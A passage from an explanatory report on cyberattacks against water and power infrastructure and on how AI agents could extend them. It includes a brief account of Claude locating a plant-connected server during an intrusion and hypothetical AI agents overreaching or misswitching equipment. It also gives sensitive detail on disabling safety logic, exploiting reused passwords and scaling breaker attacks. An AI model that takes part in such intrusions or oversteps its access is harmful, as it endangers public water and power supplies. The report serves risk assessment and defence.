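At one US site, which the agencies do not name, the attackers loaded a new program that preserved the controller's normal function but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. According to the advisory, changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning. If the attackers had done this to the water tank's controller, the level would have stayed at 50%, and staff would have discovered the missing 90% cut-off only when something else went wrong.

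This comes closer to Stuxnet and Triton than anything else in the campaign, because the attackers must have known at least which parts of the program kept the process safe. Yet the agencies report only operational disruption and financial loss, in a few cases. They don't explain why the site with the altered limits wasn't harmed more. Someone may have found the changes in time, or the process may never have reached a point where it needed the missing protection.

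The agencies' attribution is an assessment, and they have not published all the evidence for it. They can draw comparisons with an earlier campaign that began in November 2023. In that campaign, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 controllers, in the water sector and elsewhere, and replaced their programs with malicious ones.

#### Locked out of the water works

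On 26 and 27 July attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) gives the effects in the four cities that had come forward:

| City | What happened |
|---|---|
| Braham | The water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed |
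| Plymouth | Two water towers and several sewage pumping stations had communication problems, and staff ran them manually |
| South St. Paul | The attack affected automated controls, but services continued |
| Maple Plain | The attack affected automated controls, and the city declared a local emergency while services continued |

Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that no city in the state had asked residents to change how they used drinking water, which conflicts with Braham's request. On 28 July, the state's IT agency had said only that it was not aware of any active requests, so Braham's may have ended by then.

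Nine water systems in Michigan were also attacked, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), and an official said all nine were operating safely. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, cites reports from utilities in at least seven states. The effects included loss of pressure and flooding. The notice states that some of the activity degraded water operations, but it does not give the number of utilities or states that had either effect.

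Later counts are higher. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* attributes its figure to unnamed sources. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as saying it observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July. That number counts targeted systems, many of which may have kept running normally.

The attackers' method was crude. They got into controllers that were reachable from the internet and changed the passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out. According to the FBI and EPA, utilities could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped functioning.

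Neither change is a command to a pump or valve, and the notice does not explain how it led to flooding. The flooding may have happened because equipment at one site often depends on readings from another. Suppose a pump across town fills the half-full water tank and relies on the tank's controller to report the level. If the controller disappears from the network, the pump might stay on or off, so an attacker could cause an overflow or a shortage without knowing which would follow. A pump left running at 20 litres a second while nobody uses water would overflow the tank after about 42 minutes. With the pump off and the town drawing water at the same rate, the tank would empty in the same time and the pressure would drop.

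A loss of pressure can also make water unsafe to drink, because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, summarising research by the think tank CSIS, reports that a fault at a pumping station in Clayton County, Georgia, caused a severe drop in pressure, and the authorities told residents to boil their water.

#### Why most towns kept their water

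The FBI and EPA found that the impact depended on the controller's model, its function, whether it only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Losing a treatment plant's controller was a harder problem for a town than losing the level reading from a water tower, which someone could go and check.

Manual operation needs more staff, however. In New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026), Jackson Keane, who runs water treatment in Concord, New Hampshire, says that automation and remote control let his plant work with less than half the staff it would need offline. Such a plant could perhaps manage for a few days with overtime. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the attacks forced some utilities into sustained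 manual operation, so plants that use automation to save on staff can be short of workers in an emergency.

ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits staff at the water plants with quickly isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health.

To explain the attackers' success, the security company Tenable points to small utilities with little money for security. But CISA observed that the attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security programmes, according to WaterISAC. The FBI and EPA offer another explanation that fits both accounts. Outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who got into one customer's controller could repeat the method on the next.

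#### Who was behind the July attacks

Minnesota's IT agency called the attacks coordinated because of their timing, means of access and the kind of equipment affected, but could not say whether one actor was responsible for all of them. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, cites media reports that US officials considered Iranian hackers the likely culprits. Investigators were examining whether the attackers had tried to disguise their identity. Maryland Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* describes attribution as pending a federal investigation.

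The timing supports the suspicion, since the agencies had updated their warning about Iran four days before the Minnesota attacks. At least one victim in July also found altered project files, as in the earlier campaign. But most of the July attackers' work was simpler, and the Rockwell models in the FBI and EPA's notice differ from those in the advisory on Iran.

The US homeland security secretary told Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had increasingly focused on water and several other sectors, as Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports. This general statement does not establish who attacked the utilities in July. Officials had no indication that an apparent attack on a dam in Illinois, which staff blocked, was linked to other recent incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates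 apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*.

### No known use of AI

Stuxnet and Triton predate the language models that can now write code, and the published accounts of Lviv and Oldsmar do not involve AI. The FBI and EPA's notice on the July attacks does not mention AI. The advisory on the campaign that agencies attribute to Iran mentions ordinary engineering software but not AI in its description of the intrusions. Help Net Security found that nobody had publicly attributed any of the attacks on water utilities to AI.

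The separate campaign against Siemens controllers did involve AI-generated scripts. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) lists water among the campaign's main targets, but the agencies have not linked the campaign to the July attacks.

Attackers may have used AI in July without leaving a trace, because a water tower's controller would not show that an AI model had helped someone write a script on their own computer. But changing the passwords on exposed controllers is easy enough that the attackers would hardly have needed the help.

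### Disruption and lasting damage

The cases differ more in how much the attackers knew about the process than in how they got in.

| Case | Knowledge of the process | Worst physical effect reported | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Exact equipment, its layout and how to wear it out unnoticed | Perhaps 1,000 broken centrifuges | Replacement machines |
| Triton | How one make of safety controller works | Two shutdowns | The safety controllers' own checks |
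| Lviv | Which values to change in one type of heating controller | Almost two days without heating | Repairs to the controllers |
| Campaign attributed to Iran | At one site, which instructions kept the process safe | Disruption and financial loss | Unknown |
| July attacks on water utilities | Little or none needed | Pressure loss, flooding and a plant outage | Manual operation and quick isolation |
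| Oldsmar | None needed, if there was an attacker | None | An operator who was watching |

The attackers in July reached far more sites than Triton's attackers, with far less preparation, and caused more disruption to the public. Triton's attackers took years and still failed to do the damage they apparently wanted. Only Stuxnet combined access, knowledge of the equipment and a way of hiding its effects for long enough to do the intended damage.

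Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and governments and companies may have kept others secret. John Boisvert, who runs a water company in New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that there had probably been more attacks than the public knows about. A plant's owner will usually notice damage but may never learn that a command caused it. The operators at Natanz took a long time to find out why their centrifuges were failing.

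The amount of knowledge an attacker needs also depends on what the equipment does. NDTV, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that attackers with suspected links to Iran remotely heated hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery shops to as much as 49°C. The heat spoiled food, which took little expertise because everyone knows food must be kept cold. Changing only a password can also lead to a flooded pump room that needs new motors. Detailed knowledge matters most where machinery has its own protection, or where an attacker must follow the right sequence and go unnoticed for long enough to cause damage.

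### Which requirements AI could ease

Getting into an exposed controller was already easy in July, so AI would mainly let attackers try more sites. If they used the same crude method on ten times as many utilities at once, the contractors and state officials who helped in Minnesota could not help every utility.

AI could help more with using a stolen project file. The file contains the program that a plant's controller runs, while the plant's manuals may be years out of date. People need training to read that program, but a language model that reads other kinds of code well could probably explain much of it, including which lines set a limit or raise an alarm. The attackers who overrode the safe limits at one US site had apparently worked this out themselves. AI might let less skilled groups do the same, although no published case shows it.

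The file may give a maximum pressure without showing whether the pipe would burst just above that value or withstand twice as much, and it will not show a purely mechanical relief valve. To fill in missing details like these, an attacker needs drawings, measurements or someone who knows the plant. AI could help interpret drawings and measurements, but the attacker would have to obtain them first.

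Rehearsal is even harder for an AI model to replace. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested on real centrifuges, whereas Triton's attackers made an error that gave them away. An AI model might have found that error beforehand. Help Net Security describes a model in Booz Allen's laboratory that detected that its first change to the operators' screens had done nothing, then corrected it. But that model could check the result on the screen immediately. A model working on a live safety controller might not detect its error until the plant shuts down, and Forescout's researchers lost a controller to this kind of trial.

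A simulator could replace some of these tests. Yokogawa trained its Yokkaichi model on one, but Yokogawa had the owner's data and engineers who knew the process, which an intruder would lack. A simulator used to train a controller for normal operation may also model equipment failures inaccurately, because a well-run plant produces almost no data on them.

Accidental harm, including harm from an AI agent that overreaches, can happen without this preparation. The Triton attackers unintentionally shut down a petrochemical plant, and the July attackers may not have known which towns would flood.

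## How attackers have cut electricity supply

Cutting off electricity takes less knowledge of the equipment than wrecking a centrifuge, because opening a circuit breaker is a routine command. Three publicly documented attacks have cut customers' power this way, all in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Attackers also stopped equipment at power plants in Poland in 2025 and reportedly in Britain in 2026, but no customers are known to have lost power. In 2015 the attackers opened the breakers themselves, whereas later attackers left more of the work to software.

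### Ukraine, December 2015: people at the controls

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian regional distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes several people operating the breakers from outside, using the companies' own control software or ordinary remote-access tools. The three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. Phil Tonkin, who worked for the British grid company National Grid at the time, writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that operators watched their cursors move by themselves and open breakers.

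The malware that the companies found on their computers helped the intruders get in and later slowed repairs, but it had no component that could have caused the outage. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training organisation, therefore rejects some early reports that blamed the malware for the outage.

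The intruders apparently had access for more than six months before they used it. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, traces the groundwork to May 2014. The three companies ran different control systems, so the intruders had to learn to use each one. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that they tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

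The intruders also tried to prolong the outage. They erased computers, disabled the devices that carry commands to substations and scheduled power cuts to the companies' own servers. They flooded at least one call centre with calls. Staff restored power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which doesn't require a working control network. According to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, all services were back within three to six hours. Two months later, the companies were still operating under constraints.

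Counts of the affected substations range from at least 27 to more than 50. Tonkin gives 30, but one company alone reported losing 30, so the total is probably higher. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers.

The US investigators interviewed staff at six organisations but could not review the technical evidence themselves. Their account of people operating the breakers is still convincing because many separate interviews supported it. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

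### Kyiv, December 2016: malware sends the commands

On 17 December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation in Kyiv. The security company ESET named it Industroyer, and Dragos called it CRASHOVERRIDE. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), this was the first attack on a grid in which malware produced the physical effect "semi-autonomously". People still had to break into the network and install the malware, which then sent the switching commands.

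The outage lasted about an hour. Ukraine's grid company said the lost load was roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that time of night, but there is no reliable count of the customers affected.

Staff could end the outage quickly because it centred on one substation and the breakers still worked. As in 2015, they switched to manual control and closed the breakers. The malware had a component that deleted files to hinder recovery, but manual control did not depend on those files.

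The attackers probably wanted to cause wider outages and physical damage, as Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, concluded after reassessing the attack, SecurityWeek reports. The malware also tried to disable protective relays. Dragos thinks the blackout was only the first step. Staff would hurry to restore power by hand, and lines would go live again without working relays. A fault on one of those lines could have damaged equipment before anything disconnected it.

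The attempt to disable the relays failed. Slowik inferred the plan from what the malware was built to do, and only the attackers could confirm it. If he is right, the plan relied on the same kind of quick manual repair that had limited the damage a year earlier.

Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned that the malware was a framework its developers could adapt to grids in other countries. The next known version also appeared in Ukraine.

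### Ukraine, 2022: a blocked attempt and a reported success

During Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers tried to disconnect high-voltage substations with Industroyer2, a new version of the Industroyer malware set to act at a fixed time on 8 April 2022. Ukraine's national cyber response team and ESET found the malware, and the Ukrainian authorities said they had prevented the attack.

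Another attempt reportedly succeeded on 10 October 2022, the day Russia launched missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine. The security company Mandiant disclosed in November 2023 that attackers had opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation that day. Mandiant did not name the substation or say how many customers lost power, and the missile strikes make it hard to separate the effect of the hacking from that of the bombing.

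The October attackers ran a short script through the substation's existing control software, much as the 2015 intruders had used the companies' own screens, so they didn't need malware that could communicate with breakers. Mandiant estimated that they may have developed this part of the attack within two months of reaching the control system.

### Poland, December 2025: thirty farms and two heat plants

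On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

#### The wind and solar farms

At each farm, the attackers gained access to the substation that connects it to the grid. These substations are usually unstaffed, and the local distribution company monitors and controls them remotely. The attackers damaged the controllers that handle communication with the company, so it could no longer see the site's readings or send it commands. At some farms they also wiped an operator computer, and in two cases they disabled a protective relay.

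The farms kept generating electricity because the damaged controllers handled communication with the grid company, which the turbines and solar panels did not need to run. CERT Polska says the attackers' access also put generation at risk of disruption, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time.

Part of the attack used an automated program that worked through the devices in order of their network addresses. If it failed at one address, it skipped the later ones in that part of the network. The attack also failed on operator computers with a different administrator password, which the attackers could not guess.

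#### The heat plants

The larger heat plant serves almost half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network as early as March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. During that attack, security software detected files being altered and stopped the data-wiping program on more than 100 computers. The attackers tried again with a modified version, which also failed.

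The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, suffered more disruption. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water.

Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., though the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

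Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its owner first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The owner reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. If an AI agent connected to a plant stopped a turbine by mistake, staff could similarly misread the cause and destroy the evidence while restarting the plant.

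#### Many small generators with shared weaknesses

A wind farm is a small part of a national grid, but attackers can repeat one method at many farms. CERT Polska found a firewall from the same product line at every affected site, and says the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites. The attackers might therefore have used one stolen password to get into several farms' systems.

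In a hypothetical case where 30 farms each produce 20 megawatts, they supply 600 megawatts together, about as much as one large generating unit. Grid operators routinely prepare for the sudden loss of a unit that size. An attack on 300 such farms would put 6,000 megawatts at risk, so the safe outcome with 30 farms does not guarantee the same outcome with 300.

A small site can also give access to a more important one. The attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the distribution company managed. The network's settings let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and its surveys suggest that the same settings were common in Poland.

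Distribution companies in Poland usually require farms to exchange readings and commands over a simple serial link, which makes it harder to attack the companies' own networks from a farm. No similar requirement covered the administrative side of the mobile router next to that link.

CERT Polska traces much of the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had not been publicly linked to destructive attacks before. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm, the group widely blamed for the earlier attacks in Ukraine, also took part.

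### Britain, July 2026: four days offline

Hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026, but much less is known about this case. The Telegraph first reported it on 22 August. According to SecurityWeek (2026), other newspapers relied largely on the Telegraph's account, and official bodies disclosed almost nothing.

The closest source to a primary account is a short statement from the energy ministry, quoted in The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The ministry confirmed "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. It did not mention Iran, describe the attack, or say what type of plant was hit or how long it was offline. Help Net Security identifies the site as a gas-turbine plant.

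Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. The plant may have been too small to be regulated, in which case the official record of such incidents would leave out small generators. The government still took the reports seriously enough to brief the heads of energy companies, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

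It is also unclear what the attackers controlled. An expert quoted by Security Magazine says they reportedly got into a poorly secured PLC, which may have run only a supporting system such as a water tank. Losing the water supply could stop the plant even if the attackers had no access to the turbine controls, though such access would be more dangerous.

A plant's downtime is a poor measure of a blackout. In this case, the plant was reportedly offline for far longer than the Ukrainian outages lasted, but no customers are known to have lost power, presumably because other generators made up the shortfall.

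### From manual to scripted commands

| Attack | What issued the commands | Effect on customers | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | People using the companies' own systems | About 225,000 lost power, for up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Malware | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Manual switching, and failed parts of the malware |
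| Ukraine, April 2022 | Malware set to a timer | None, according to officials | Defenders found it |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | A script run through the substation's control software | An outage of undisclosed size | Unknown |
| Poland, December 2025 | Automated attacks on some devices, with people probably directing others | None | Spare grid capacity, security software and backups |
| Britain, July 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Other generators, presumably |

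Attackers have automated more of the work since 2015, but the blackouts have not grown larger. The attack that people carried out by hand still has the highest published number of customers affected. This suggests that the speed of the commands was not what limited attackers, though six cases with different targets don't prove that automation makes attacks weaker.

A script lets a small team act at many sites at once without a person at each screen, but it can do only what its author planned for. The 2015 intruders could see which breakers had opened and adapt at each company. The Polish program could not handle a failed step, and the 2016 malware's attack on the relays failed because of a mistake in the code.

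The October 2022 attackers used a short script to automate the switching through the substation's software, so attacks have not simply progressed towards more complex malware. This approach needs less specialised programming, but attackers still have to get into the control system and understand how operators use it.

### What an adaptive AI agent would add

An AI agent could combine the flexibility of the 2015 intruders with the reach of a script. It could read an operator's screen, send a command, check the result and try something else if nothing happened. Many copies could do this at different sites. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory recovered from failed steps this way, though not on a working grid.

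There is no public evidence that AI issued a command in any of these attacks. The only known trace of AI is at the Polish manufacturing company, where a language model probably wrote part of a data-wiping program. CERT Polska found that the program's method of overwriting files, apparently meant to save time, was much slower than overwriting them completely. The program was ordinary malware for office computers, so it gives little indication of how well a current model would handle a substation.

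An AI agent might have fixed some of the failures in past attacks. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers failed to connect to several motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. An agent that noticed the failure could have looked again. But the attackers also failed repeatedly to log in to the plant's firewall because they lacked the password, and persistence alone would not have helped an agent get in. At the larger plant, the security software reacted to what the attackers' program did to files, so whether a person or an AI launched the program would have made no difference.

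The failed attempt on the relays in 2016 is harder to judge. An agent might have found the mistake while testing the malware, but so might a more careful programmer. During the attack, the agent would have needed a way to tell that the relays were still working. Even with the relays disabled, the damage Dragos describes would have required a fault or unsafe conditions when staff restored power.

#### How much preparation AI could save

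The attackers in 2015 spent more than six months preparing. AI could probably shorten some of that work, such as mapping networks, reading manuals and learning three unfamiliar control systems. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude took only hours to find a server connected to the plant.

Attackers do not always need months. At the smaller Polish heat plant, they reached the network on 18 December and stopped the turbine 11 days later. CERT Polska describes a week of reconnaissance but dates specific activities to only a few days of it. The attackers struck several targets on the same morning, so they may have spent much of the remaining time waiting, and AI would not shorten a delay they chose.

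A faster start could still matter to defenders, because an agent that finished in a day would give staff far less time to find it than intruders who stayed in a network for six months would. But an agent that scanned and tested equipment very quickly might be easier to spot. These attacks don't show which effect would be larger.

#### Why repair by hand would still matter

An AI agent that controls every screen in a control room cannot stop a crew from closing a breaker by hand if the crew can first block remote commands to it. But the agent could open breakers at more sites than the available crews can visit.

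Suppose a company has ten crews, and each crew needs 30 minutes to reach and restore a substation. They can restore 50 substations in two and a half hours. If an agent opened breakers at 500 substations, the same crews would need 25 hours. The company would have to decide which areas to restore first, even if no equipment was damaged.

The attackers would still have to gain access to all 500. In 2015 they needed three separate intrusions to reach three companies' substations. An AI agent could reduce the effort each intrusion takes, but the equipment, passwords and staff would differ in each network. The risk is greater where one control room commands hundreds of substations, or where many small generators share the same password.

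## How a disturbance spreads through a power grid and how bad it can get

An unauthorised command that opens the breakers at one substation cuts off the customers that substation serves. Whether anyone else loses power depends on how the rest of the grid, mostly its automatic equipment, reacts over the next few seconds. The attacks in Ukraine stayed fairly local, but faults, software failures and human error have blacked out whole countries.

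### Why generation must match demand

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. The small buffer is the kinetic energy of the heavy rotors that turbines spin in conventional power stations. These rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power, and the remaining rotors supply the difference from their kinetic energy. This slows them down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A sudden drop in demand speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency.

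Engineers call this resistance to change inertia. It determines how fast the frequency starts to move:

**initial rate of frequency change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)**

- f₀ is the normal frequency, in hertz.
- ΔP is the power suddenly lost, in gigawatts (GW).
- S is the combined rating of the spinning machines still connected, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit of generator capacity close to the gigawatt.
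- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), from the Texas grid operator, defines it as a machine's kinetic energy at normal speed divided by its rating. With an H of 4 seconds, the rotors hold enough energy to supply their full rated output for four seconds.

The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so rotors that slow by 1% lose about 2% of their energy.

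Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds and an S of 50 GVA loses 2 GW of generation. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 50), or 0.25 Hz a second. Halving H doubles the rate to 0.5 Hz a second. The table extends the example to the hypothetical 20-megawatt (MW) wind farms from the discussion of Poland. It shows how long the frequency would take, if nothing slowed its fall, to reach 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding starts in Europe.

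| Sudden loss | H = 4 seconds | H = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 GW (30 wind farms) | 0.075 Hz a second, 13 seconds to 49 Hz | 0.15 Hz a second, 7 seconds |
| 2 GW | 0.25 Hz a second, 4 seconds | 0.5 Hz a second, 2 seconds |
| 6 GW (300 wind farms) | 0.75 Hz a second, 1.3 seconds | 1.5 Hz a second, 0.7 seconds |

Reserve capacity normally slows a disturbance. Grid operators pay the owners of some generators and batteries to hold back this capacity, which responds automatically as soon as the frequency moves. Continental Europe keeps enough of its fastest reserve to cover a loss of 3 GW, and all of it must be active within 30 seconds. Slower reserves then take over and bring the frequency back to normal.

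If the reserves are too small or too slow, relays disconnect blocks of customers to prevent a larger blackout. This is called load shedding. Generators have to stay within certain limits to avoid damage, and a frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 Hz can black out the whole system, according to *Project Inertia* (2023), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

The study also treats a frequency change faster than 1 Hz a second as a danger in itself. The example grid would reach that rate if it lost 8 GW. Wind turbines and solar panels connect through power electronics and usually add little inertia, so the same loss moves the frequency faster as they replace conventional power stations. ENTSO-E projects that more of the ways Europe's grid could split would exceed the limit in 2040 than in 2030, unless operators act.

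### How one disconnection causes the next

In a cascading outage, each disconnection overloads or destabilises further equipment. Suppose three identical lines bring 1,800 MW into a city, 600 MW on each, and each can carry 800 MW. If one line trips, the other two have to carry 900 MW each. They heat up and sag until they touch something or their relays disconnect them. If the three lines had been carrying 1,500 MW in total, the remaining two would have carried 750 MW each and stayed in service.

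Operators try to run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. An attacker who disconnects several components at once exceeds what the rule covers, and bad luck or a bad calculation can do the same. ENTSO-E describes five occasions between 2003 and 2021 when the continental European grid broke into separate parts.

| Split | What started it | Effect |
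|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | A heavily loaded line arced to a tree | Italy lost power for between 3 and more than 10 hours |
| Western and central Europe, 2006 | Operators switched equipment without calculating the effect first | Automatic shedding of about 17 GW, with 15 million people affected |
| Turkey, 2015 | Operators misjudged how much power the grid could carry during maintenance | More than 70 million people lost power |
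| Balkans, 2021 | One overloaded substation component tripped | Local outages in Romania |
| Spain and Portugal, July 2021 | A forest fire short-circuited a line | Shedding of about 4.9 GW |

In each case the grid was heavily loaded and moving power over long distances. The same command could therefore do much more damage on one day than on another. A switching mistake by an AI system might cause no outage on a Sunday with low demand but could cause a large one during a heatwave.

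### North-eastern America, 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), it interrupted 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Nearly two hours before the collapse, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Operators relied on its visual and audible alerts to learn of events on their part of the grid, and they did not know the alarms had stopped. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to a bug in the roughly four million lines of code on the company's energy management computer. Over the next two hours, several power lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, and each loss put more power on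 the remaining lines. The overload eventually spread beyond Ohio, and most of the blackout then happened within minutes.

The software caused a partial loss of view without disconnecting anything. Operators did not receive the warnings that would have prompted them to act in time. Investigators later calculated that shedding about 1,500 MW in north-eastern Ohio, less than 3% of the demand eventually lost, could have stopped the cascade. AI tools that sort and summarise alarms could fail in the same way, especially if operators stop checking the raw list.

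Sources disagree about how much the software was to blame. IT World Canada quotes the interim report as saying that the failure "may have contributed significantly", and adds that investigators found no evidence of sabotage. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, blames the people and organisations whose job was to prevent problems such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line, rather than the problems themselves. The task force likewise put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communication and training as well as for the untrimmed trees. Its *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the blackout had been preventable and called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties.

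### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began as a voltage problem. Alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it in one area raises the voltage there, and too little lowers it. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces a surplus, which other equipment has to absorb. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location and has to be controlled locally.

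That morning Spain's grid was lightly loaded and had plenty of solar power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation, describes how its defences against high voltage fell short:

- Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
- Some conventional generators did not absorb as much as the rules required.
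- Operators had to switch shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during earlier oscillations, when the voltage was low, and only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and mainland Spain and Portugal then lost power.

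The first three losses add up to 2.01 GW. EPRI (2025), the US research institute, notes that Iberia had enough reserve for a 2 GW event and plenty of inertia. But reserves add active power, and the grid needed something to absorb reactive power. Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

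UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. Early arguments about the blackout had focused on renewable energy and inertia. UKERC, a British energy research centre, instead blames rules that let renewable generators connect without controlling voltage, although they are technically able to. Spain's grid operator had already asked to change those rules and was waiting for approval.

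The panel found that generators without limits on how fast they change output could respond to a new setpoint so abruptly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. If software sends similar setpoints to many generators at the same moment, the combined effect is a large disturbance to the grid, even if every setpoint is valid, authorised and looks routine to the generator's owner. Limiting the rate of change reduces this risk whether the sender is a trading program, an AI agent or an intruder.

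The overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal was also brief. Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report. That was too short to count on Europe's incident scale, which includes an overvoltage only after 30 seconds.

The Spanish government found no sign of a cyberattack. The panel's account of the voltage collapse is well supported, but ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel could not explain some of the early generator trips because Spanish data was missing.

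### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators begin what is called a black start with the few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. The first station energises a short stretch of line and then supplies another station. Operators add customers in small blocks, because each block slows the rotors and a large one could stop them. Fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on together, so a block may draw more than it did before the blackout. Operators then match the frequency and timing of neighbouring restored areas and connect them.

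Spain had eight such islands by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts to create them had failed, and some lines had tripped repeatedly. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, after nearly 12 hours, and the Spanish one at 04:00, after nearly 15½. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that specialists considered this very fast for such a large outage. Digital Substation calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years, since a plant that has never practised may not start when needed.

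Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco. A grid can restart considerably faster when a neighbouring grid still has power, and part of the continental grid kept running in all the European blackouts that ENTSO-E reviewed. ENTSO-E expects the loss of an entire interconnected grid to be much more serious and warns that prolonged outages could become national catastrophes within days.

#### Why damaged transformers matter

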